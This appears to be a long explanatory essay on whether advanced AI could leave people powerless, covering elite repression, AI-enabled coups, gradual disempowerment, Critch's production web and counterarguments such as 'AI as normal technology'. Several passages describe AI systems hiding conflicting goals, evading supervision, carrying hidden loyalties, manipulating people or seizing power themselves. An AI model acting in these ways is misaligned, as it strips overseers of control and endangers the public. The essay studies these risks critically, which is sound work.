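An elite that attacks people because it fears revolt must believe that they can still do it serious harm, and that force is cheaper or more reliable than paying them to keep the peace. Following earlier research, Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries often gave up wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Unrest would do elites less harm if machines ran the factories. Even then, killing would rarely be the cheapest form of repression. Carvalho cites work by Beraja and co-authors, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that this quelled it. A government that can find every organiser has little need to massacre people. Fear is more likely to lead to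 killing where surveillance fails and people are strong enough to alarm their rulers but too weak to defeat them.

Owners might also want the land, water or energy that people use. They would seize it only if they wanted more than they could get elsewhere, eviction cost less than buying the residents out, and no court could stop them. These conditions would lead to dispossession more readily than to killing. James Hunter's *The Making of the Crofting Community* (1976) describes a precedent in the Scottish Highlands. Landlords there made money from kelp, which their tenants gathered and burned for its alkali. While the price was high, landlords wanted the tenants to stay and supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After the price collapsed in the years after the Napoleonic Wars, many landlords evicted tenants to make room for sheep, and encouraged or forced them to emigrate.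 Some were the hereditary chiefs of the people they evicted. A modern owner would face voters and stronger property rights. But evicted Highlanders could look for work in Glasgow or Canada, while people evicted under full automation would have no such work to find.

Ideology can lead to killing that brings the killers almost nothing. Those who control the armed forces would only need to believe that some group is an enemy, or that people who contribute nothing have no right to live. Nazi Germany acted on a version of the second belief. In 1940 and 1941 it gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people, whom Nazis called "useless eaters". Officials calculated how much food and money the murders had saved, which was trivial for a state of that size. The case shows that people can treat economic uselessness itself as a reason to kill, but it doesn't show how often they would, since most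 rich societies support many people who cannot work and regard this as ordinary decency.

Indifference is the easiest of these motives to believe in, because the people in charge could cause harm without ill will, just by doing nothing. Suppose that a company's data centres draw so much water that the wells in nearby villages run dry. Today the villagers might sue, vote for a stricter regulator or block the road. Such side effects would kill on a large scale only if all these methods failed and nobody with resources chose to help. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quotes, imagined robotic industries that bid against each other for matter, energy and space, "incidentally" pushing prices beyond what humans could pay. He thought that governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output. He had in mind robots that compete on their own account, but human owners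 could have the same effect.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Rulers who wanted to attack their own people have always needed help. An order to fire on a crowd passes through ministers, officers and soldiers, and depends on officials who supply fuel, vehicles and lists of names. Any of these people can refuse, delay, desert or warn the victims. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow, but members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

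Refusal doesn't always prevent an attack. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders went ahead, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. But rulers can't know in advance how many soldiers will refuse, and that uncertainty restrains them even in countries where soldiers usually obey.

Automated forces could remove a ruler's uncertainty about whether soldiers will obey. Drones have no relatives among the people they are sent to attack, and one set of instructions can govern ten thousand of them. The ruler would not have to share the spoils with an army or worry that it might change sides. This uniformity could also protect people. If developers built military AI systems to reject unlawful orders, every machine would refuse at once, which no conscript army has ever done. The public's safety would then depend on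 who writes the instructions and who can change them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, apply this reasoning to the seizure of power. They argue that past coups needed the cooperation of many people, and that AI able to replace those people would let a very small group, or even one person, succeed. The danger grows if the head of an institution can make its AI workforce loyal to him personally rather than to the law. It also grows if someone can build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people come to rely on, or if only a few people have access to the most powerful capabilities.

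A later interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), covers three ways this might happen. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled armed forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The third might be the hardest to recognise in time, because each step could look legal.

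These arguments concern systems more capable than any army now has, and they assume that the systems would obey the plotters. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* doubts that the plotters would stay in charge. They would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it, so a badly aligned system could take power for itself. A successful coup would not itself give the winners a motive to attack the population, but it would remove the people who could refuse orders and the courts that could object, so everyone else's safety would depend on what a handful of people wanted.

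### The comparison with colonial rule

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome. Most people would fall into misery, and the elite might even exterminate them. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

One of the two processes in Carvalho's scenario is the end of mutual dependence between classes. He contrasts this with feudalism, in which a lord needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and owed protection to the peasants who worked for him. In the future, a rich family might convert its car factory to make robots that grow its food and run its household. The family would hire nobody and sell nothing that the state could tax. Carvalho expects sympathy and a shared national identity to fade as contact between classes disappears. He writes that the elite "might see no reason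 for the masses to exist" once robots can provide what it wants for less energy than human workers use.

The other process is a decline in human ability. Carvalho's example is AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that performed like the median entrant in programming contests. Its 2023 successor beat 85 per cent of entrants. Students who read about this may decide not to learn programming. The same system might then beat 95 per cent of the next generation without having improved. Firms would automate more work, which would discourage more students. The decline could spread, because people pick up skills from colleagues and work habits from neighbours.

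Carvalho compares this possibility with colonial rule. Colonial governments confiscated land and children and attacked religious rituals, hunting and fishing. Many communities lost ways of life that had lasted for thousands of years, and their members struggled to keep up the old practices or enter the new economy.

The scenario assumes human-level AI, capable robots, an elite that feels little obligation to others, and institutions that fail to adapt. It does not require a monopoly, because Carvalho thinks that even if cheap AI weakened the leading AI companies, people with capital and connections could still use it to do without workers. He gives no probability and accepts that AI could instead bring abundance and freedom. He also cites evidence that AI currently makes customer-support staff, diagnosticians and programmers more productive, so the collapse in ability is a prediction about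 later systems.

The colonial comparison is weak in several ways. Colonial governments used force, and European diseases killed much of the population of the Americas, whereas Carvalho's student gives up programming because it no longer seems worth learning. Colonisers were outsiders, and most of the people they ruled had no vote in London or Madrid. Many owners of AI companies live in democracies, where the public could still vote to restrain them.

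Colonisers often needed the people they harmed. In the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, agents took hostages to force villagers to gather rubber, and many historians estimate that the population fell by millions. The villagers' labour was valuable, but this did not protect them because they could not safely withhold it.

Settler colonies in Australia and North America fit the fear better. The historian Patrick Wolfe, whose work Carvalho cites, argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that settlers there mainly wanted land, so they tried to remove the inhabitants by killing, expelling or assimilating them. Wolfe contrasted this with the treatment of enslaved Africans, whose owners wanted their labour and profited when their numbers grew. His cases support the specific claim that people are in danger when they keep a stronger group from something it wants.

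Carvalho mentions a milder precedent in a footnote. Japan's samurai lost their military value once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. The new government turned their stipends into bonds, and its army crushed those who rebelled in 1877. The samurai lost their rank and much of their way of life, but the state did not try to exterminate them.

### Whether a rich elite would gain anything

The main objection to these scenarios is that people rich enough to ignore everyone else would gain little by harming them. If machines multiply output, supporting the population might cost the owners only a small part of what they have. Mass killing would be risky, and most people, including many of the elite, would find it repellent. A common reply is that mass violence usually comes from insecurity rather than the hope of profit, so wealth does not remove the motive.

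Research on mass killing gives this reply considerable support. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) studied 147 wars from 1945 to 2000. Mass killing was much more likely in guerrilla wars, especially when the guerrillas had strong civilian support or posed a serious threat to the government. Governments that could not catch the fighters attacked the civilians who fed and hid them. Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) compared 126 internal wars and regime collapses, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. The risk was higher in autocracies and where the ruling elite held an ideology that excluded some group. All of her cases were already crises, so her results help explain why some crises turn into mass murder but not what would start a crisis in a stable country.

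On this evidence, an elite that felt completely secure would have little reason to attack anyone. The danger would be greater during the transition, while owners still felt vulnerable, or in a conflict between rival elites if one side believed that part of the population supported the other. But powerful rulers do not always feel secure. Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, when no organised opposition was able to remove him.

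Profit may matter more than the reply suggests. In *Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), Esteban, Morelli and Rohner model a ruling group that has to share a country's income with another group. Killing members of the other group destroys income that comes from their work, but income from oil or diamonds remains and is shared among fewer people. The model predicts more mass killing where resource income is high and labour is unproductive, and the researchers find support for this in data on countries and ethnic groups. The risk also rises when institutions limit how unequally the rulers can divide the income, because the rulers can then get more per head only by reducing the number of people who share it.

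Full automation would create a similar situation, since the country's income would no longer depend on most people's work. It would also give rulers a reason to resent a law that guaranteed everyone an equal share of what the machines produce. But the incentive depends on how much each person costs to support. If output became so large that supporting one more person made no noticeable difference to the owners, they would gain almost nothing from having fewer people to support.

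## The view that everyone, owners included, loses control to AI systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that eventually no human may be in charge, unlike in the scenarios of a neglectful state or a murderous elite. Companies, governments and private citizens could hand AI systems one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until people can no longer steer the economy, culture or the state. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, and the systems' owners would lose control along with everyone else.

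### Six claims and two kinds of control

The argument has six steps.

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and also because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
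4. These systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's governments and markets mostly serve human wishes, not that they are just. They add to older arguments a distinction between explicit and implicit control. Suppose a government orders its benefits office to stop paying anyone who misses an appointment. Claimants can exercise explicit control by going to court or voting against the government. Implicit control occurs when a clerk notices that one claimant was in hospital that morning and leaves her payments alone. Nobody designed the clerk as a safeguard,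 but the office needs clerks, so the government has to act through people who may object to what they see. If software replaces the clerks, claimants can still sue and vote, but the office no longer has staff who might hesitate to carry out the order.

Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may be the more important kind, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. It also has a downside, because clerks can be prejudiced or corrupt. The researchers accept that an automated state might have less petty corruption and better public services, but they worry about what happens when the orders themselves are bad.

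### The economy, culture and the state

Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee almost anywhere because customers pay the farmers, plant scientists, lorry drivers and baristas who supply it. Most customers have money because they work. In the United States, according to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers. If AI systems did the work, workers would no longer receive most of the money. Coffee drinkers would then have less influence over what the economy produces, and buyers of chips, power and data centres would have more.

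Employers would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. A company has to pay a human clerk at least the minimum wage and often owes tax on her pay, but software brings few comparable obligations. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how companies might hand over control. In its scenario, a financial firm's AI trades better than human traders, so rival firms buy similar systems. Later, a company's board overrules its AI, and the share price plunges because the AI had the better strategy. The early users feel successful, and by the time they want to change direction, it is too expensive.

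Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas and habits that compete to spread. Until now, a belief that ruined its followers could spread only so far, because it died out with them or lost out to healthier beliefs. If AI systems can write, pass on and consume ideas, a harmful belief could keep spreading without human followers.

Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The case shows that machines can carry a cultural pattern that nobody meant to pass on, but it is poor evidence of a drift beyond human control. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating,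 it did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their products to suppress it.

Kulveit and colleagues largely share Drago and Laine's view that governments that need their people treat them better. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in schools and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations. A government that no longer needed its people might still hold elections. But a minister could ask one AI system which law to pass and another to draft it, and the courts could rely on a third to interpret it.

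David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper who used to lead a team at Anthropic, discussed this in an interview with Wiblin in August 2025. He expects voters to keep electing candidates who promise to protect human jobs. He also expects the winners, whichever party they come from, to find no workable way to do it because of competition with other countries.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

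Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes in each domain. The milder one is relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less control. The more severe one is absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People live comfortably on dividends or benefits while AI systems direct most spending | People cannot afford land, energy or food, although the economy is rich |
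| **Culture** | Human art flourishes but is a small part of what circulates | AI systems manipulate people for purposes that people can't follow or resist |
| **State** | People vote, but officials depend on AI advice that they can't check | The state treats people as a nuisance, and they can't understand its laws |

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the milder outcome with the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence in the countries where they live. The comparison understates the harm, because these peoples lost most of their land and many of their lives before this artistic revival.

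Relative disempowerment would not obviously be a disaster. Most individuals already have almost no influence over the world economy, but today other people do, and large numbers of people acting together can change its course. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with people living happily in a society managed well by benevolent AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would still have lost the power to direct resources towards goals they choose, and would have no way to stop the milder outcome from turning into the severe one.

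### Why one system may not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between markets, governments and public opinion can do harm as easily as good, though people often expect governments to restrain markets and public opinion to restrain governments. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway both politicians and public attitudes. An AI company could similarly use what it saves on wages to lobby against limits on automation and to promote friendly coverage on platforms it owns. According to the paper, most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in frontier AI. Weaker limits would let the AI company and its customers replace more workers, which would give it more money for lobbying. The state could redistribute the money, but people would then depend on the state.

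The tobacco example also supports the other side. Doctors, courts, campaigners and voters eventually turned against the industry, and smoking among American adults fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to under 12 per cent in 2022. So one system can correct another even when a rich industry resists. But the correction took more than half a century, and it came from people whose votes and professional judgement still mattered. The argument for a spiral is strongest if AI spreads faster than that and reduces those people's influence.

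### How people could die without a hostile AI

In the most concrete path Kulveit and colleagues describe from lost influence to death, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, much as competing robotic industries do in Moravec's scenario. Food could then become more expensive while films, medical advice and software became almost free.

Suppose a family spends a tenth of its income on food and heating. Its income grows by 3 per cent a year, but competition for land and energy raises the cost of these basics by 8 per cent a year. For nearly thirty years, the money left over for everything else grows. It then shrinks, and after 49 years the basics cost more than the family's whole income.

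Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects a similar sequence, with a long period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling in size, until some basic resource runs short. People would then be outbid for resources, and the government might also regard it as criminally decadent to keep a few dozen of them on an acre of land when the same resources could run millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving.

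People who own their land are safer than the family in the example. Rising land prices make them richer, and they don't have to sell. They would be in danger only if something else went wrong, such as a land tax they couldn't pay, confiscation, pollution, or the loss of the factories that make their medicines and tractor parts. A government could also reserve farmland for food. Duvenaud admits this is one of the vaguer parts of his story. He thinks it is plausible that people will always collect some small income from the machine economy, and that keeping them alive will be very cheap, but he wouldn't want to rely on it.

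### Critch's production web

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch had told a version of this story in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his stories, humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it.

In one of them, companies adopt AI systems that help with management. Companies that automate more can make deals faster, and they prefer partners that can keep up. Largely automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities start to trade mainly with each other and with manufacturers that can build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from outside. Board members can't tell whether their companies still serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone is sure of the answer, the facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs.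 Farmland, drinking water and even oxygen dwindle, because the machines don't need them.

Critch explains why firms might end up trading without human customers, which Slate Star Codex's example of steel and robot companies did not. Each firm gains by automating and by dealing with other firms that have automated.

He has more trouble explaining why the companies would stop serving their shareholders. If each firm's AI does what the shareholders want, they can spend their dividends on food and clean water. Owners who spend some of their profits get richer more slowly than firms that reinvest everything, but the difference can be small. Suppose human owners reinvest 95 per cent of their returns and everyone else reinvests 99 per cent, and all earn the same rate. By the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold, the human owners' share has fallen by about a third, but they are nearly 7,000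 times richer than when they started.

A quick collapse would therefore need another cause, such as war, companies whose AI managers pursue growth for its own sake, or damage to air and water that nobody has to pay for. Critch evidently thinks such causes are likely. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thinks the last deaths would most likely occur between 2040 and 2050. This estimate is one researcher's personal judgement and is far more pessimistic than the argument about competition alone can justify.

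### Landowners in the industrial revolution

Some people hope to escape the permanent underclass by buying shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning from Beren Millidge, who compares today's investors to the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's capital and controlled its politics before the industrial revolution. The aristocrats could have bought the new factories and railways, but entrepreneurs who started with much less overtook them within a century or two.

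Millidge thinks human investors could lose ground to AI systems in the same way. Fast growth tends to come from new kinds of business, and index funds miss much of it because they buy shares in companies that are already listed. Investors also know less about a company than its managers do, and they would know even less about one that AI systems had founded and ran. They would therefore miss some of the new wealth, and these small losses would compound. If the human share of all wealth shrank by 1 per cent a year, it would halve in 69 years, or in less than 14 at 5 per cent a year. Millidge expects that people might meanwhile live far better than they do now, so the argument is that they could lose relative power, not that they would become poor.

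The aristocracy did better than the comparison suggests. Many landowners earned royalties on coal or rents from growing cities, and the family of the Duke of Westminster, which owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia, is still among the richest in Britain. The landowners also lost economic and political power to other people, who could own factories in their own names and sit in Parliament. AI systems can do neither today. For human owners to lose power in the same way, AI systems would have to hold assets themselves or control companies so completely that ownership meant little. The history does show that a group that owns most of the existing capital may not end up owning most of the new capital.

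### Borretti's three steps

In June 2026, the writer Fernando Borretti argued in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that even billionaires with shares in the leading AI companies would lose everything. He assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people and more cheaply, and he describes society in 2036 as a pyramid. AI systems and robots at the base do all the work, a very thin layer of owners sits above them, and the state at the top enforces property rights.

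In Borretti's scenario, most workers lose their jobs first. A few keep theirs because customers like dealing with a person, or because somebody has to take the blame when a medical AI system makes a mistake. The government taxes the automated economy and pays welfare to the rest. This step follows almost directly from Borretti's premise, which he says he can't prove.

In Borretti's account, owners lose control next. They do no work, command no soldiers and run no ministries, so neither the machines nor the state depends on them. He expects a state fighting a war for survival to arrest them and take their companies. Seizing businesses normally reduces output later, because people stop working hard and investing when they expect to be robbed. But an aligned AI would go straight back to work for its new owner, so he thinks the seizure would not reduce output.

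That depends on what the AI is aligned to. For the seizure to work, the AI would have to obey whoever held the shares afterward. If its makers had trained it to follow the law, it might refuse to cooperate until a court had approved. If they had trained it to be loyal to themselves, it might take their side. Borretti assumes that the state would never let companies own autonomous weapons, but a company that wrote the weapons' software could influence them without owning them.

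Even if the machines were perfectly obedient, a seizure would have drawbacks. The existing data centres would keep running, but investors who expected the seizure would build the next ones abroad or not at all. A state that already owned a fully automated economy could order its AI systems to invest, so this deterrent would be strongest before full automation. Some of the company's suppliers and data centres would probably be in other countries, which could retaliate.

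Law can also restrain a government in wartime. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no power to do so, and he gave the mills back. Unlike the war Borretti imagines, that war did not threaten the country's existence, but in anything less than a war for survival a government could raise taxes instead of seizing companies. Borretti's second step is plausible for a fully automated state that is fighting for survival and whose machines will obey any new owner. It is much weaker as a general reason to think that shares will be worthless.

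Finally, the humans in the government lose power. They sleep, have less knowledge than their machines and take longer to decide, so a state that waits for them may lose to one that doesn't. Borretti expects leaders to become figureheads who choose from options drawn up by AI systems, which could already predict their choice. He considers the objection that democracies have tended to outcompete autocracies, but answers that this would be irrelevant against far superior minds, just as a democracy of apes would lose to an autocracy of humans.

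Speed matters more for some decisions than for others. A navy may have to let software shoot down an incoming missile, but it has time to ask a human whether to start a war or make peace. Slowness has occasionally been useful, too. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm. Rivals can also agree to keep people involved. The American and Chinese presidents declared in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country can easily check whether the other complies. Borretti's point about the list of options is harder to answer, because if leaders know only what their AI systems report, their control depends on whether the reports are honest and complete.

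### How this differs from a deliberate takeover

In the better-known account of AI takeover, AI systems develop goals that conflict with human wishes, hide them, and use their superior planning to seize power. In gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours explains, the systems can follow their instructions throughout. Competition pushes the people and organisations that use them to hand over control.

The warning signs of a deliberate takeover would also differ from those of a gradual loss of control. A company can test whether its model lies or tries to escape supervision, but no test of a single model would reveal that thousands of firms and ministries had stopped making their own decisions. People might be able to identify the system responsible for a takeover and try to switch it off, while a gradual loss of control might never include a single event that alarmed anyone.

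A gradual handover would also make a deliberate takeover easier. Qureshi (2026) argues in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that AI systems have a better chance of gathering the resources to disempower people if they already fill crucial roles in the economy. Today a rogue system would need people to mine copper, repair power lines and make chips, so it would have to hire, deceive or threaten them. In an automated economy, it could use robots. People who grew suspicious might be unable to switch the system off without stopping their own food deliveries, and there might be nobody left who knew how to run a port by hand.

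Duvenaud thinks this combination is the most likely future. He told Wiblin that he expects humanity to go partway down the gradual path and then fail at alignment or suffer a faster takeover. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but he defines doom as the loss of almost everything he values, which could happen without everyone dying. If he counted a world of thriving, competing machines as a good outcome, his figure would drop to 5 or 10 per cent. Most of his pessimism therefore reflects his view of which futures are worth having, as well as his confidence that competition will win.

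### Whether aligned AI would be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not solve the problem. For example, two shipping companies might each have an obedient AI manager and a board that meets every week to review its decisions. One board cancels the meetings so that its AI can act faster, and the company starts to win contracts. The other board would rather keep its meetings, but it cancels them too so that it doesn't lose the business. Both boards have then lost control, although both AIs did what they were asked.

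The obvious reply is that an aligned AI could warn both boards where they were heading and help them negotiate a rule that every shipping company must hold the meetings. It might also make such a rule easier to enforce by checking records that no human inspector has time to read. 80,000 Hours lists the hope that advanced AI will help people through these problems as one reason to think the issue is less pressing. This is a good reason if the boards want to keep control and still have time to agree, but it does not help when the user's own aim is the problem. For example, an AI aligned with a government that wants to keep protesters off the streets would help it do so very effectively.

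Duvenaud expects governments to want to restrict protest. If a third of the population has no job, he argues, many of them will have time to campaign and block roads, and AI to help them do it. A state that allowed this might collapse, so even a democratic government could decide to impose restrictions.

Borretti doubts that alignment could last. He imagines that a superhuman mind would regard its duties to people as a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder regards a compulsion, and would want to be rid of them. This assumes, without evidence, that a machine would resent its training as a human might. His other argument, which does not need that assumption, is that people who depend on perfectly benevolent machines still cannot resist if the machines change. So alignment would remove some of the dangers, such as managers that hoard profits or pursue growth for its own sake, but not rivalry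 between companies or states. It would also leave open whose wishes the machines serve.

### Jedlička's critique

The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes this case in detail in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He examines the paper by Kulveit and co-authors and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He welcomes their attention to politics and culture but thinks they treat technology as the cause of change and people as onlookers. He also argues that feedback in both accounts only ever makes matters worse.

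*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a formal model of this loss of control. In the simulation, institutions neglect slow dangers in favour of visible crises, lose the ability to plan, and lock in outdated values, and each problem worsens the next. The loss of human control becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence about real governments.

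Jedlička expects resistance instead. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to corrupt training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The people who lose jobs this time will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and radicals who have lost out to it. He also thinks that countries will diverge, since the European Union has stricter laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and the Chinese state tightly controls its economy. A uniform slide into powerlessness therefore seems unlikely to him.

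His main new idea is the "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect AI to surpass them. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If enough people believe that machines are about to take over, however, they may force governments to prevent that, which would make the prediction false.

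Jedlička is right that smooth decline is only one possibility, and that Kulveit and co-authors say little about revolt in their paper. But he doesn't show that revolt would succeed or specify when resistance would win. He accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before any upheaval, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

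Kulveit and co-authors already offer a partial reply. They expect AI surveillance and policing to make protest less effective, and Duvenaud predicts a crackdown, with mass activism as a cause of lost freedom. Kulveit and co-authors also argue that differences between countries may not help. If some countries limit AI and others don't, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least control. This reply assumes that unrestricted countries would pull ahead economically and that governments could not agree on common limits.

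Timing may decide whether people can limit the use of AI. After striking for nearly five months, the Hollywood writers won such limits because the studios still needed their scripts. The Luddites fared worse. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them, although those soldiers were human and could have refused.

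## The views that people will stay needed, or be secure without being needed

People who reject these fears usually do so for one of two reasons. Some expect employers and customers to keep paying for human work. Others accept that the work may disappear but think people could live well without it. A nurse is secure because a hospital needs her. An 85-year-old whom no employer needs may be just as secure, because she has savings, a vote and a legal right to a pension. Either woman could lose her security while the other kept hers, the nurse if better machines took her job and the pensioner if the government stopped paying pensions.

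### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that people will stay needed is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have enormous effects. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own.

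Their case depends on how long a technology takes to change the economy after its invention. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, described four stages. AI models improve, companies build products on them, early users try the products, and organisations then restructure around the technology. He expects the last stage to take decades. Factory owners first replaced steam with electricity without changing anything else, and it didn't work. The gains came some forty years later, after they had rebuilt their factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired people. He thinks this reorganisation has hardly begun for AI, even in software. Early figures fit a long delay. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan reported that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5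 per cent of working hours.

One cause of delay is that AI systems are less reliable than their test scores suggest. An AI agent that gets 70 per cent of its tasks right might succeed at the same seven tasks in ten every time, and a company could then hand those seven over. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, and somebody would have to check everything. According to Narayanan, the usual tests would give both agents the same score of 70 per cent. His team measured reliability separately, including whether an agent gives consistent results and whether it can tell when it has failed. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

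He also thinks that people overestimate how much of a job AI speeds up. A software engineer decides what to build, writes the code, delivers the product and takes responsibility for it. AI mainly speeds up the coding, which he puts at perhaps a third of the work. On that figure, even instant coding would let an engineer produce only one and a half times as much. If lower prices led customers to want twice as much software, employers would need more engineers. He gives translation as an extreme case. Machines came close to human quality almost a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

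Narayanan expects people's work to shift from doing tasks to directing AI that does them. He compares a future professional to a crane operator, who lifts nothing herself but decides where the load goes. He therefore advises people to build skills that complement AI. He thinks people who spend the next few years trying to get rich before their skills lose value may miss the best time in history to learn.

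The two researchers have qualified their argument since 2025. Narayanan now says that the framework holds "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that self-improvement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, because many delays occur elsewhere. Testing a new medicine, for example, can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. But he accepts that people might not be able to stay in control in some distant future.

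Writing in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan also separated their claim about jobs from their claim about safety. They argued that slow adoption by organisations protects jobs, but that attackers can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace, but say that institutions need "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose.

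This is mainly an argument about the next few decades. If organisations take thirty years to adapt, a 50-year-old accountant can probably retire before AI replaces her, but her grandchildren may never find similar work. The delay would also give governments time to prepare. Drago and Laine could accept all this and still expect the intelligence curse they describe to arrive later.

The harder question is whether directing AI will remain a job for people. A crane needs an operator because it can't decide where to put the load. If an AI system made better decisions than its supervisor, keeping the supervisor would add cost without improving the decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions whether the word "normal" would fit a world where human chief executives deferred to AI on many decisions. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, asks what work would be left and suggests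 that the original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

Narayanan's answer is partly political. He says that a world in which AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people would already be "dystopian", even if the systems were aligned, and he wants policy to prevent it. This fits his 2025 essay with Kapoor, which offered "AI is normal technology" as a prescription as well as a description and a prediction. But it means human supervisors might keep their jobs because the law required them, and the law would then have to survive pressure from companies that could save money by removing them.

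### Work that customers want a person to do

Some customers may prefer a person even when a machine does the job better. Chess programs have been able to beat the world champion since the 1990s, but millions of people still follow human champions and very few follow tournaments between programs. A frightened patient may want a nurse who has been frightened herself. People may also want someone to take responsibility when things go wrong. A surgeon can lose her licence and a judge has to explain a sentence in public, but nobody can punish a machine in a way that satisfies the victim of its mistake.

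In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib suggest that demand for human work of this kind may grow as people become richer. They also point to the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet still takes four players as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories make cars and clothes with less and less labour. Concert tickets therefore become more expensive compared with these goods, and if people still want to go, live music takes a larger share of their spending. Goldstein and Salib say that wages could rise or fall as this happens.

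Total pay for human service could be large even if customers spent only a small part of their income on it. Suppose an economy produces 100 today and workers receive 60 of it. Machines then raise output to 1,000, and buyers spend 5 per cent of that on work they want a person to do. Workers would receive 50, or five sixths of what they earn now. Many goods would also be cheaper, though housing might not be.

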